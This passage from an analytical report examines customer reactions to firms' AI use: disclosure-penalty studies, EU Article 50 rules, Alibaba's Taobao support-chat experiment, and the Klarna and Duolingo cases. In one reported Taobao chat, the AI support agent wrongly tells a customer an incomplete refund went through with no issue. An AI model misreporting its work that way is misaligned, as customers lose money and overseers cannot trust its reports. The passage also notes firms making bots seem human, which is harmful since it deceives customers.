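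- Another group had to judge the text on its objective quality instead of its artistry.

None of these reliably reduced the penalty. Giving the AI a name and a face seemed to increase the penalty in one experiment, but two follow-ups did not reproduce that result.

Lower ratings don't necessarily mean lower sales. One of the experiments let participants give up a ten-cent bonus to read another text, and the AI label had no significant effect on how many did so. This is only weak evidence that labels don't reduce sales, because ten cents is far less than the price of a book, and the plain AI label did not significantly lower the text's appeal in that experiment either. The experiments mostly measured ratings, so they provide little evidence on whether readers who rate a story slightly lower also stop buying.

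### Labels that changed little, or helped

Labeling political messages as AI-written, by contrast, did not make them significantly less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on participants' opinions, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it, even though 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

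In a chat window, an AI label may tell people nothing new. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants discussed policies with a chatbot. In the group that saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Zhu and Molnar's uninformed readers showed no such awareness, probably in large part because people expect a bot in a chat window but not behind a personal message. Being asked afterwards may also have made some participants think of AI for the first time.

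Telling participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce its influence, although only 79.1% remembered this notice, compared with 97.8% for the AI label. A warning was less successful in the online shopping task used in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which reports two studies with 2,012 participants. Some participants read that the chatbot would promote certain products and saw a "Sponsored" label next to those products. The researchers concluded that such disclosures appear insufficient to let shoppers see how the AI is influencing them. Customers can therefore know they are talking to an AI and still not notice influence they would have reason to complain about.

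In one advertising experiment, disclosing the use of AI increased responses. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads?*, by He, Huang and Meng, compared posts for a new shampoo brand written by a company's employees, by ChatGPT, or by both together. The researchers advertised the posts in June and July 2023 on Weibo, a Chinese social network, where each appeared about 48,000 times. Without labels, all three kinds did equally well. Opening a post with the statement that ChatGPT had written it raised responses by 48.1%, from about 126 per post to about 186. For posts written by people and ChatGPT together, disclosure raised responses by 30.6%.

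However, most of the additional responses were clicks to read more, not likes, and the researchers did not report sales. ChatGPT was still new, and He and colleagues expect such attention to fade. They also surveyed 1,055 people, who scored all three kinds of copy. Labels raised scores by 2.96% for ChatGPT's copy and by 4.17% for human copy, so part of the apparent liking for AI may be a liking for labels. Several days after the experiment started, Weibo cut it short by banning posts labelled as ChatGPT's work.

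| What people learned | Result |
|---|---|
| The sales caller was a bot, before the conversation (Luo and colleagues) | Purchases down by more than 79.7% |
| A professor used AI for grading (Ober) | Students' trust down 16% |
| A graphic designer used AI (Ober) | Clients' trust down 20% |
| An AI had written a story, though a person really had (*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*) | Appeal down 0.39 points |
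| An AI had written a policy message (Gallegos and colleagues) | No significant change in opinions |
| ChatGPT had written a shampoo advertisement (He and colleagues) | Responses up 48.1% |

These figures measure different things, so the table can't show whether the penalty has shrunk since 2019. It fits the idea that people mind most when they rely on someone's judgment or value the effort behind the work. A policy argument can persuade readers no matter who wrote it, and a shopper can click on a shampoo advertisement out of curiosity. To test this idea, researchers would need to vary the task while keeping the customers and the wording of the disclosure the same.

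### When silence pays

A firm that expects a penalty for disclosing its use of AI has a reason to stay silent, particularly since most customers can't tell on their own. The main argument against silence is that somebody may find out, and Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls furthest when a third party exposes the AI use. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) suggests that openness may therefore be the better policy in the end.

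Whether it is depends on how likely exposure is. Let *d* be what a firm loses by disclosing, *e* what it loses if somebody exposes it, and *q* the probability of exposure. Silence has the lower expected cost when

*q* < *d* / *e*.

If exposure harms a firm twice as much as disclosing its use of AI, staying silent does less harm on average only when the chance of exposure is below 50%. If exposure is ten times as harmful, the chance must be below 10%. Schilke and Reimann compared disclosure with exposure that had already happened, so their result shows that exposure does more harm, but not how likely it is in a real market.

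Whether a firm gains by staying silent also depends on the size of the disclosure penalty. A firm like the one in Luo's study would lose about 80 of every 100 sales by disclosing. If the chance of exposure were 5%, the firm would have to lose about 1,600 sales when exposed, or 16 times its current volume, before disclosing became the better choice. If disclosing reduced sales by only 5%, a loss equal to its current sales would be enough. A large company could easily lose more than that if a scandal over one chatbot damaged the rest of its business.

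Large firms also face more potential whistleblowers. Suppose, for illustration, that each customer independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the firm. The chance that at least one does so is about 1% with 1,000 customers, 10% with 10,000 and 63% with 100,000. Most firms that secretly use AI on a small scale would then not be exposed, and customers would hear mainly about large firms.

Suspicion alone doesn't expose a firm, because the firm can deny using AI. An accuser usually needs evidence of how the work was produced or a source inside the firm. Schilke and Reimann propose using AI detectors to enforce disclosure in workplaces, but detectors make mistakes too, so a firm that used no AI might also have to defend itself.

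Some firms stay silent about using a bot and also make it sound more human. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan report a field experiment on a platform whose voice bot calls drivers. The platform later adopted their proposals for making the bot more humanlike. Such changes can make calls more pleasant without deceiving anyone if the bot also identifies itself, but otherwise they make it harder to recognise as a bot. Researchers at the University of Cologne have registered a trial, *Justification for AI Use* (2025), to test whether a small change to the opening sentence of a fully automated customer call makes customers more willing to engage.

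Firms and customers disagree about how common disclosure is. Aissist, a company that sells AI for customer service, cites a 2026 survey by the communications company Twilio in which 81% of brands said their AI identifies itself immediately, but only 22% of consumers said it does. The gap suggests that consumers miss many of these notices. It doesn't prove that firms are lying, partly because the two groups were not describing the same conversations.

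If only one firm discloses that it uses AI, customers who dislike AI may leave it for a competitor that uses just as much without saying so. A legal duty on every firm to disclose removes that disadvantage. Firms that use AI could still lose customers to competitors that employ people, but those customers would be responding to a real difference between the firms.

### What Article 50 requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems to ensure that people who interact directly with a system are informed that it is AI, at the latest when the interaction starts. A system's "provider" is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under their own name. A retailer is therefore a provider if it builds its own support bot, or if it modifies another company's system and runs it under the retailer's own brand.

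Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a banner or greeting that plainly identifies the AI is usually enough to inform customers. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a general notice that "Services on this website use AI", nor is calling the bot an "assistant". The retailer whose model signs its replies "Anna" would therefore have to add something clearer. The bot must also disclose that it is AI when a customer asks. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes this behaviour as a general standard for AI models and tests it on 7,000 text cases and 42,000 voice cases. On the phone, the notice has to come at the beginning of the call, which rules out the late disclosure that reduced the penalty in Luo's experiment.

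The rule exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, and cases in which it is obvious that the person is dealing with AI. The Commission reads the second exception narrowly. It wants "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience, and more caution where that audience includes children or elderly people. Its examples of obvious cases include coding tools that only professional developers can use. A firm might cite the 98% of participants who knew without a label that they were chatting with a bot, and argue that its own chatbot is obvious too. But the Commission says a helpdesk chatbot still needs a notice if customers may take its replies for a person's.

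Many other kinds of AI substitution fall outside the first paragraph because the customer never interacts with the system directly. If an employee properly reviews an AI draft and then sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee, and nobody has to mention the AI. It isn't enough that a person could have stepped in. But the customer can't tell whether the employee checked the reply carefully or sent it without reading it.

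Article 50's fourth paragraph covers deepfakes and some published text. Anyone who uses AI to produce text that informs the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. A quick spelling check doesn't count as a review. The Commission lists fantasy novels, most product descriptions and a consultant's advice to a client as examples of text the rule doesn't cover.

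| What the customer receives | Does Article 50 require a notice to the customer? |
|---|---|
| A support reply straight from a chatbot | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| A support reply that AI drafted and an employee reviewed and sent | No |
| A sales call from an AI voice agent | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| An AI-generated fantasy novel | No |
| A consultant's advice to a client, which AI has altered | No |
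| An AI-generated book on climate change that nobody reviewed | Yes |
| An AI-generated news summary that an editor has checked | No |

The customers who most need to be told about AI are therefore often not told. Someone who buys a novel or a consultant's report has less reason to suspect AI than someone who opens a chat window, who may already suspect a bot. Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video, which can include the text of a novel, but a reader would need a detection tool to see the mark.

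Other EU consumer law may fill part of the gap. Traders must tell buyers about the main characteristics of a service before they sign a contract. The Commission thinks the use of AI may be one of these characteristics when AI drives the service itself, as in virtual coaching, even if its use is obvious. But this depends on a judgment about each service. The Commission's guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

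### Dates, fines and complaints

The EU amended the AI Act just before Article 50 took effect. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems but gave firms no extra time to start telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The only grace period in Article 50 was for machine-readable marks, which providers had until 2 December 2026 to add if their generative systems were on the market before 2 August.

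Firms that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office has a limited role, mainly where the same company provides both the system and the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) warned that most member states were not on track to set up their authorities by the August deadline.

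An authority can act on its own initiative or after a complaint, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain. This gives customers a formal way to prompt enforcement, but it works poorly when the AI is hidden. Customers can easily report a notice that is hard to find, but they will report a missing one only if they suspect they are dealing with AI. The better the bot imitates a person, the fewer complaints the authority will receive about it. Routine inspection avoids this problem because an inspector can ask the firm which of its conversations involve AI.

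### A state rule and a right to a human

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower than Article 50. It forbids using a bot online to deceive a person in California about its artificial identity in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. A firm that clearly discloses the bot does not break it. Since the law requires an intention to mislead and covers only online communication, a telephone bot like Luo's would seem to fall outside it, as would a support bot that handles a late refund and sells nothing. Article 50 covers both, whatever the firm intended. According to Aissist, Maine and Utah also prohibit chatbots from posing as people where customers could be misled, and California's AB 1609 will ban the practice for large businesses from 2027.

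Customers who know they are dealing with a bot may still have no one else to talk to. EU Directive 2023/2673 addresses this for financial services sold at a distance. Under national rules that apply from 19 June 2026, consumers who use a firm's online tools, such as a chatbot, can request and obtain human intervention before they sign a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Firms could also use these requests to find out where the bot is failing customers, even those who never file a complaint, by counting how many ask for a person and at what point in the conversation.

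## Replacing human chat agents with AI at Alibaba: a randomized experiment

When a firm such as Klarna or Duolingo announces that it will replace human work with AI, nobody can observe how the same customers would have reacted to human workers. An experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba comes close to providing that comparison. In August 2024, Alibaba let AI answer some of the support chats on Taobao, its main shopping platform, and randomly chose which workers would hand chats over to it. Researchers published the results in May 2026, including what happened to customers' ratings and whether customers had to come back with the same problem.

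### How the experiment worked

According to the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, a language model sorted incoming chats into those the AI could try and those that went straight to a person. Fewer than 10% were eligible for AI. Of the 647 workers who took part, 345 formed a control group and handled all their chats themselves. The other 302 supervised the AI in eligible chats and answered the rest as before. The experiment ran from 15 to 31 August. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the experiment, when people handled every chat.

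The AI used the customer's orders and earlier chats to identify the problem and asked questions to clarify it. It then followed Taobao's standard procedures, which specify the permitted actions and reply templates for routine requests. Human workers follow the same procedures. Software monitored each AI chat and passed it to the supervising worker if it detected signs of frustration or a request beyond the AI's abilities. The worker could also step in earlier.

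After a chat, customers could rate the service from one to five. They rated 17% of chats, and the average was 3.57. The researchers also measured the retrial rate, the share of chats after which the customer came back with the same problem within seven days. The rate was 43%. Alibaba treats retrials as a sign of whether it solved the problem.

Alibaba randomised workers rather than customers, but its routing software distributed chats as before, and the mix of problems stayed about the same. The researchers compared how each group's results changed after Alibaba introduced the AI, so pre-existing differences between the groups don't affect the estimates.

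The researchers do not report whether Alibaba told customers that they were chatting with an AI. A few details suggest that it may not have been obvious. The researchers mention that failed attempts by the AI can raise doubts about "the identity or competence of the service provider", and they illustrate their measures with an invented chat that opens by telling the customer they are connected to "your service representative". Earlier in 2024, Taobao's customers also chatted with a simpler chatbot first and could move on to a person if it failed. If that was still true in August, some customers may have assumed that the next agent was human. These details are not conclusive, so the experiment measures the combined effect of what the AI writes and any effect of customers knowing or suspecting that it is an AI.

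### Lower ratings, but about as many repeat contacts

Ratings of AI-eligible chats fell by 0.412 points compared with the control group. Taobao's ratings cluster at the two ends of the scale, so the drop is equivalent to about 10 in every 100 customers who left a rating giving one star instead of five. The chats also became 16.8% shorter.

The retrial rate, the share of customers who came back, rose by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five points. When the researchers grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the estimate was 2.5 points and was statistically significant. The AI may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved, though the change was small compared with the 43% who came back anyway.

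The gap between ratings and solutions is clearer in the chats that the AI finished alone. The researchers matched each AI chat with one handled by a control worker, using factors including the kind of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past results. They then grouped the 11,069 matched AI chats by whether and how each one reached a person.

| Who finished the chat, and why | Share of AI chats | Duration | Retrial rate | Rating |
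|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI, alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No significant change | −0.858 |
| A worker, after software detected a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| A worker, after software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| A worker who decided to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |

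The table gives the researchers' duration figures, which they read directly from a regression on a logarithmic scale. Reading them this way exaggerates large falls and understates large rises. After conversion, the chats that the AI finished alone were about 48% shorter, and the chats with frustrated customers were about 50% longer.

Where the AI finished alone, the retrial estimate was close to zero and fairly precise, with a plausible range from about −2.4 to +1.2 points, but customers still gave much lower ratings. Together, the four groups imply an average fall in ratings of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 from the main analysis. About two thirds of that fall comes from chats that the AI finished alone, where neither the software nor the supervisor had seen a reason to bring in a person.

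Software-triggered handovers worked well when the problem was technical. The chat took longer, but customers rated it about the same as one that a person had handled from the start. Handovers to calm a frustrated customer went badly. They tended to come late in the chat, and workers then put in less effort, sending about nine messages instead of ten and less often explaining or following up on their own initiative. The researchers suspect that workers had little hope of satisfying these customers. Pay may also have mattered, because workers earned a quality bonus on ordinary chats, while their pay for AI-eligible chats depended only on volume.

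Some of the poor result for frustrated customers probably wasn't caused by the AI. The researchers could match AI chats to human chats by how they began, but they sorted the AI chats by what happened later. A customer who became angry with the AI might have become angry with a person too, but the matched human chat was usually similar only at the start. For chats that the AI finished alone, the same problem should make the AI look better, because those chats had shown no sign of trouble serious enough for a handover. Their ratings still fell by 0.858 points.

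### What a rating measures

The researchers think customers disliked the AI's style of communication, since it solved problems about as often as people did. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Customers who recognised the AI may have rated it lower for being a machine, as customers did when Luo's sales bot identified itself. *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, a registered trial, could help separate the two explanations. Students bring prepared service problems to human and AI agents, with each agent's identity hidden. If they still rate the AI lower, the cause must be something in the conversation, unless some students guess which agent is the AI.

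A low rating suggests that a customer noticed something, but it doesn't show what they blamed. Customers who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Customers rated 23% of chats in the comparison involving frustrated customers and 16% in the comparison involving chats that the AI finished alone. Angry customers may have been more likely to leave a rating, which would give them extra weight in the average.

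Retrials also miss some failures, because customers who give up or accept a wrong answer don't come back. In one chat in the researchers' materials, a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The AI apologised, then said the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The customer kept asking where the money was, and eventually a human worker found that the refund had left out a fee and paid the rest. If the customer had believed the AI, the chat would have looked like a quick success and might have received five stars.

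Ratings and retrials are therefore useful for different things. Alibaba could clearly see from the ratings that customers felt worse after a chat. A regulator would have learned little from them about whether customers were losing refunds, because the large fall in ratings came with little or no increase in repeat contacts.

### How the fall disappears in an average

AI-eligible chats made up only 5.8% of the total. In the other 94.2%, which people still handled, the supervising workers' ratings rose by 0.091 points compared with the control group. A rough estimate of the effect on the overall average is

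0.058 × (−0.412) + 0.942 × 0.091 ≈ +0.06.

The average doesn't fall, even though customers rated the AI-eligible chats much lower. This is an approximation, because the researchers averaged results by worker and day, and AI-eligible chats may not make up exactly 5.8% of the chats that customers rated. Their own estimate for all chats was +0.055, which is not statistically significant. Overall retrials didn't change significantly either, and chats became 3.2% shorter.

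The rise in the other chats seems to be a real benefit. Workers who no longer had to answer every routine question switched away from their remaining customers less often. They spent about six seconds less per chat on other things, and the quality bonus gave them another reason to focus on these customers. The unchanged average therefore accurately describes Taobao's customers as a whole, but it hides that one group got service it liked better and another got service it liked less.

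AI can also have negative effects on other work. Zhang and Narayandas's *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* found that AI in a meal delivery company's chat channel worsened the mood of agents who also worked in other channels.

Even without the rise elsewhere, the fall would have been very hard to see. If 5.8% of chats get ratings 0.412 points lower, the overall average drops by only 0.024 points. With ratings as variable as Taobao's, about 290 ratings of AI chats and 290 of human chats would usually be enough to detect the 0.412-point gap. Detecting a 0.024-point drop in the overall average would take about 86,000 ratings before the switch and as many after it, assuming nothing else changed.

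Alibaba could find the fall in ratings because it had labelled every chat, including those in the control group, as eligible or ineligible for AI. An outsider who saw only the average rating of Taobao's support could not have found it. The lower ratings did not stop Alibaba from beginning to roll out the system to all workers on 1 September, the day after the experiment ended. This was probably before anyone could have analysed the ratings as thoroughly as the researchers later did.

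### When AI writes suggestions for a human agent

Earlier the same year, Alibaba tested a different use of AI on Taobao. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 support workers with less than a year's experience, about half of whom received an AI assistant for four weeks in January and February 2024. The assistant showed the worker, but not the customer, a suggested diagnosis of the problem and a solution, which the worker could send with one click, edit or ignore. Workers used a suggestion in about a fifth of chats, so some customers received AI-written text from a human agent and couldn't see where it came from.

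This time ratings rose by an average of 0.042 points for workers who had access to the assistant. Ni and colleagues estimate that using it would raise ratings by 0.184 points. Workers also identified problems 7.9% faster. But the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. The assistant could help workers respond faster and explain things better, but it could not authorise refunds that Taobao's procedures didn't allow.

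Ratings rose in one of Alibaba's two experiments and fell in the other, while retrials stayed about the same in both. Customers don't seem to object to AI-written sentences as such. They may like them when a worker picks the good ones and adds the rest of the conversation, but dislike a chat made up entirely of them. But the two experiments used different systems and handled different chats, so the contrast doesn't prove that the worker's judgment made the difference.

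The average gain didn't extend to the best workers. Ratings rose by 0.812 points among the fifth of workers with the worst previous ratings and fell by 0.283 among the fifth with the best, whose customers also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues found that when the best workers used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and took longer to reply. Some of the pattern could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The worst-rated workers with access improved by about 0.80 points between the two periods. If the assistant caused a gain of 0.81, equally poorly rated workers without it would not have improved at all, which would be surprising.

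Zhang and Narayandas also studied how customers reacted to AI suggestions, in a year-long field experiment published in *Management Science* and summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. The experiment covered more than 250,000 conversations and 138 agents, who received the suggestions on different, randomly chosen dates in 2021. With AI, agents replied 22% faster and their messages showed more empathy. The researchers measured sentiment in the customers' own messages, rather than relying on the few who leave ratings, and found that customers ended their chats in a better mood.

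Customers with repeat complaints were an exception, and their mood barely improved. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* describes a customer who kept receiving the wrong deliveries after the company opened a new fulfilment centre. The AI could trace the errors to the new centre, and the company offered credits, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution". The customer had experienced the failure several times, and better messages did not hide it. This is more encouraging for customer feedback as a check, since the dissatisfaction reflected a problem the company hadn't fixed.

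Many customers in the experiment first talked to a fully automated chatbot. If it failed and a human agent then replied very quickly, customers suspected that they were still talking to the bot, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. They were wrong to think that no person was there, although an AI may well have drafted the reply. Slower replies improved their mood. Agents seem to have sensed that they could be mistaken for bots, because they were slightly less likely to use the AI's exact wording when the chatbot had just failed to understand a customer. A firm could exploit the same finding by delaying a bot's replies to make it seem human, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit.

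### What newer systems may change

Taobao's AI dates from August 2024. It handled a small set of routine requests and finished about a third of them without help. Newer systems handle more. Gupta, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe support agents that answer customers on their own and turn to a person when the system's confidence is low. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) reports a system that learns from human operators' choices and completes 45% of support sessions without them. Operators' average working time per customer fell by 39%, from 227 to 139 seconds.

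A fall in ratings would be easier to detect if AI handled a larger share of chats. If the Taobao effects stayed the same at a firm where AI was eligible for 45% of chats, the average rating would drop by about 0.14 points, and roughly 2,700 ratings before and after the switch would usually be enough to detect the drop. At around 18% of chats, lower ratings for AI chats would exactly cancel the gains elsewhere. The effects probably wouldn't stay the same, because customers may like chats with a newer model better, and workers who receive only the difficult cases may have less time for each one.

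Firms may also stop asking customers how well the AI did. For the system that completes 45% of sessions, operators graded how correctly each case had been resolved, without knowing whether the AI or a person had handled it, and found no significant difference between the two. This tests correctness more directly than retrials do, and could catch a wrong answer that a customer had believed. But the measures reported for the live trial do not include customers' ratings. A session also counts as fully automated if the customer stops replying, unless an operator had already stepped in, so someone who gave up in frustration would raise the automation rate as much as someone who got a refund.

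## Klarna and Duolingo: customers' response to announced replacement

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, and Duolingo, an American language-learning app, both announced that AI would take over work done by people, so their customers didn't have to detect the change. But this makes the customers' reactions harder to interpret, because people who have read the news may be angry about lost jobs or start looking for faults even if they haven't received worse service. Timing helps separate the two causes, since people can react to news the same day but to lower quality only after using the changed work.

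### Klarna's claims for its AI assistant

On 27 February 2024, Klarna published results from the first month of an AI assistant built with OpenAI. The assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, or two thirds of the company's customer service chats, which Klarna said was equal to the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11. Fortune (2024) reported that the company expected its profit to rise by $40 million as a result.

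The satisfaction claim may compare easy enquiries with harder ones, a problem the Alibaba experiment avoided by randomising. An AI assistant mostly finishes easy enquiries and leaves the rest to people. Suppose customers give human agents 4.4 out of 5 for easy enquiries and 3.8 for hard ones, while the AI takes only easy ones and scores 4.0. If two thirds of the agents' remaining chats are hard, the agents also average 4.0. The overall scores are then equal, although customers rate the AI 0.4 points lower for the same kind of enquiry. Klarna's announcement gave no breakdown that would rule this out.

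The technology writer Gergely Orosz tried Klarna's assistant in 2024 and found that it recited the company's help documents and quickly handed him over to human support. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, quotes him calling it "a filter to get to customer support". Orosz did praise it for not making things up.

The savings are also hard to verify. Fintech Takes found in Klarna's stock market filing that customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The larger fall, in 2023, came before the assistant existed. According to The Information, Klarna credited the assistant in the same filing with saving $39 million in 2024, slightly more than the whole fall in these costs that year. That is possible if costs would otherwise have risen as the business grew, but the totals alone aren't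 enough to confirm it.

### "Lower quality" and steady satisfaction

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He said Klarna was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

Later that month, however, Klarna told investors that satisfaction had held steady since it introduced the assistant. CX Dive, a trade publication, reported that Klarna's customer service costs had fallen from $0.32 per transaction in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025.

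Both statements could be true if the assistant gave poor service mainly to the minority of customers with difficult problems. In *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) quotes Siemiatkowski as saying something similar, that AI is often better at basic tasks such as checking a payment, while customers with complex problems tend to be happier with a skilled agent. As at Taobao, an average over all chats could hide worse service for these customers.

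| Date | Work that Klarna credited to the AI assistant | What Klarna said about quality |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 700 full-time agents | Satisfaction equal to human agents, 25% fewer repeat enquiries |
| May 2025 | 800 full-time agents | Too much focus on cost had lowered quality, but satisfaction was steady |
| November 2025 | 853 full-time agents | Satisfaction equal to human agents |

### How far Klarna reversed

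Klarna gave the AI more work after the supposed reversal. When Siemiatkowski spoke to Bloomberg, the recruitment drive had brought in two freelance agents. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first" and still wouldn't replace employees who left. Klarna hoped the freelancers would eventually replace the few thousand agents it employed through outside firms, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. They would then be replacing other people rather than the AI. In June, Siemiatkowski was presenting human help as a premium service, according to Davis (2025) in *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*.

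By November 2025 Klarna put the assistant's total savings at $60 million. CX Dive pointed out that Klarna's quarterly costs for customer service and operations had still risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year. Klarna also had 32% more active users, so the cost per user had fallen by about 10%, and the increase in total costs doesn't show that bringing people back made service more expensive.

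Klarna's staff also kept shrinking, from about 5,527 employees in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*, which attributes the fall to a hiring freeze and to people leaving. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Siemiatkowski was still relying on about 20% of staff leaving each year. In November, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced another assistant, which shops for customers through WhatsApp and iMessage.

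The promise that customers can reach a person is most of what remains of the reversal. Elliott Advocacy, which helps consumers with complaints, says that Klarna sends most first contacts to AI. The group advises customers to type something like "speak to an agent". Even that option may not be very new, since the assistant was already passing Orosz to human support in 2024.

### Whether complaints caused the change

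Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna's customers had complained about generic answers and an assistant that couldn't handle complicated questions. Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* also reports that customers were dissatisfied before Klarna returned to human agents. Neither account gives the number of complaints or shows that complaints persuaded Klarna to act. The Better Business Bureau, a private American organisation, listed 2,647 complaints against Klarna over three years, but these cover every subject, including billing.

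Siemiatkowski's own explanation, in Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), was that the company had "over indexed" on cutting costs and had spent six months correcting this. He was talking about strategy across the whole company, not just customer service. Dropping the software supplier Salesforce had saved about $2 million, for example, but he said investors would care more about growth and what Klarna offered its customers.

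He gave that interview as Klarna was listing its shares in New York, so he had reason to emphasise growth and service. Leggett wondered whether the earlier talk of savings had also been aimed at the listing. If so, Klarna may have changed its message to match what investors now wanted to hear, regardless of what customers said.

Customers didn't leave in numbers large enough for outsiders to see. Klarna's 32% growth in active users came after the assistant had been answering most chats for a year and a half. Growth then slowed to 7%, with 122 million active users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Klarna (2026). The assistant is an unlikely cause of this slowdown, which came after Klarna had promised access to people. Klarna's user numbers are also a poor measure of its support quality, because someone who picks Klarna at an online checkout may never need to contact it.

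Complaints may well have contributed to the change, for instance by reaching managers who already doubted the quality of service. But there is at least as much public evidence for the influence of cost, investors and the company's own assessment of quality, and the change was small.

### Duolingo's "AI-first" memo

Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, posted a memo to staff on LinkedIn on 28 April 2025, saying that the company would be "AI-first". It would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do, and teams could hire only if they couldn't automate more of their own work. Two days later Duolingo released 148 language courses made with the help of generative AI.

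Users filled the comments on Duolingo's TikTok and Instagram accounts with criticism. Some said they had deleted the app and given up long "streaks", the app's count of consecutive days of practice. In May the company temporarily removed all posts from both accounts.

The anger began within days, before Duolingo could have phased out many contractors under the new policy, so most of it must have been a reaction to the news. An earlier cut supports this, because it caused Duolingo much less trouble than the announcement did. At the end of 2023, the company ended its work with about 10% of its contractors, partly because of AI. Some users objected when the press reported it in January 2024, but by the end of that year the app had 51% more daily users than a year before.

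That growth doesn't prove the lessons stayed as good. Language teaching is partly a credence good, since a beginner in Korean can't easily tell whether a sentence sounds natural. If AI made the sentences slightly worse, the learners most likely to notice would be those who already knew the language well and so needed the app least.

Von Ahn responded to the criticism in May, writing on LinkedIn that he did not see AI replacing what Duolingo's employees did and that the company was hiring as fast as before. In August he told the *New York Times* that he hadn't given enough context and that Duolingo had never laid off full-time employees. These assurances were about employees, so they left in place the most concrete part of the memo, which was about contractors.

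### How much growth the backlash cost

Von Ahn also said how the backlash had affected the business, which executives rarely do. On the August 2025 earnings call, he said it was why daily users had grown by only 40% in the second quarter, the bottom of the 40% to 45% range that Duolingo had expected.

A year earlier the app had about 34.1 million daily users. Growth of 40% took it to 47.7 million, and growth of 45%, the top of the company's forecast range, would have taken it to 49.4 million. If the backlash explains the whole difference, Duolingo had about 1.7 million, or 3.5%, fewer daily users than it would otherwise have had. Against the middle of the range, the loss was about half that. These estimates depend on the company's forecast being right, and no outsider can check what would have happened without the memo.

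Part of the loss may have come from Duolingo's own response to the backlash. The app had attracted many users through strange and rude social media videos starring its owl mascot, but the company switched to milder posts to improve the mood in its comments. According to the summary in StatementDog's *Duolingo Inc (DUOL) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, management said in November that daily users had clearly picked up once the "unhinged" posts returned. An analyst on that call, quoted by Dolphin Research, still asked how far American marketing was from normal. Some of the missing users were therefore probably people who never saw one of the owl videos, rather than learners who left in protest.

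| Quarter | Daily users | User growth over a year | Revenue growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 (before the memo) | 46.6 million | 49% | 38% |
| April to June 2025 | 47.7 million | 40% | 41% |
| July to September 2025 | 50.5 million | 36% | 41% |
| April to June 2026 | 58.7 million | 23% | 18% |
| July to September 2026 | 64.9 million | 29% | 14% |

The memo probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown in this table. Two quarters after it, Duolingo (2025) still reported 36% more daily users and 41% more revenue, and Game Industry Library's *Duolingo* records 34% more paid subscribers. User growth was lowest in early 2026, almost a year after the memo. That growth was measured against early 2025, when Duolingo had attracted huge attention by pretending that its owl had died.

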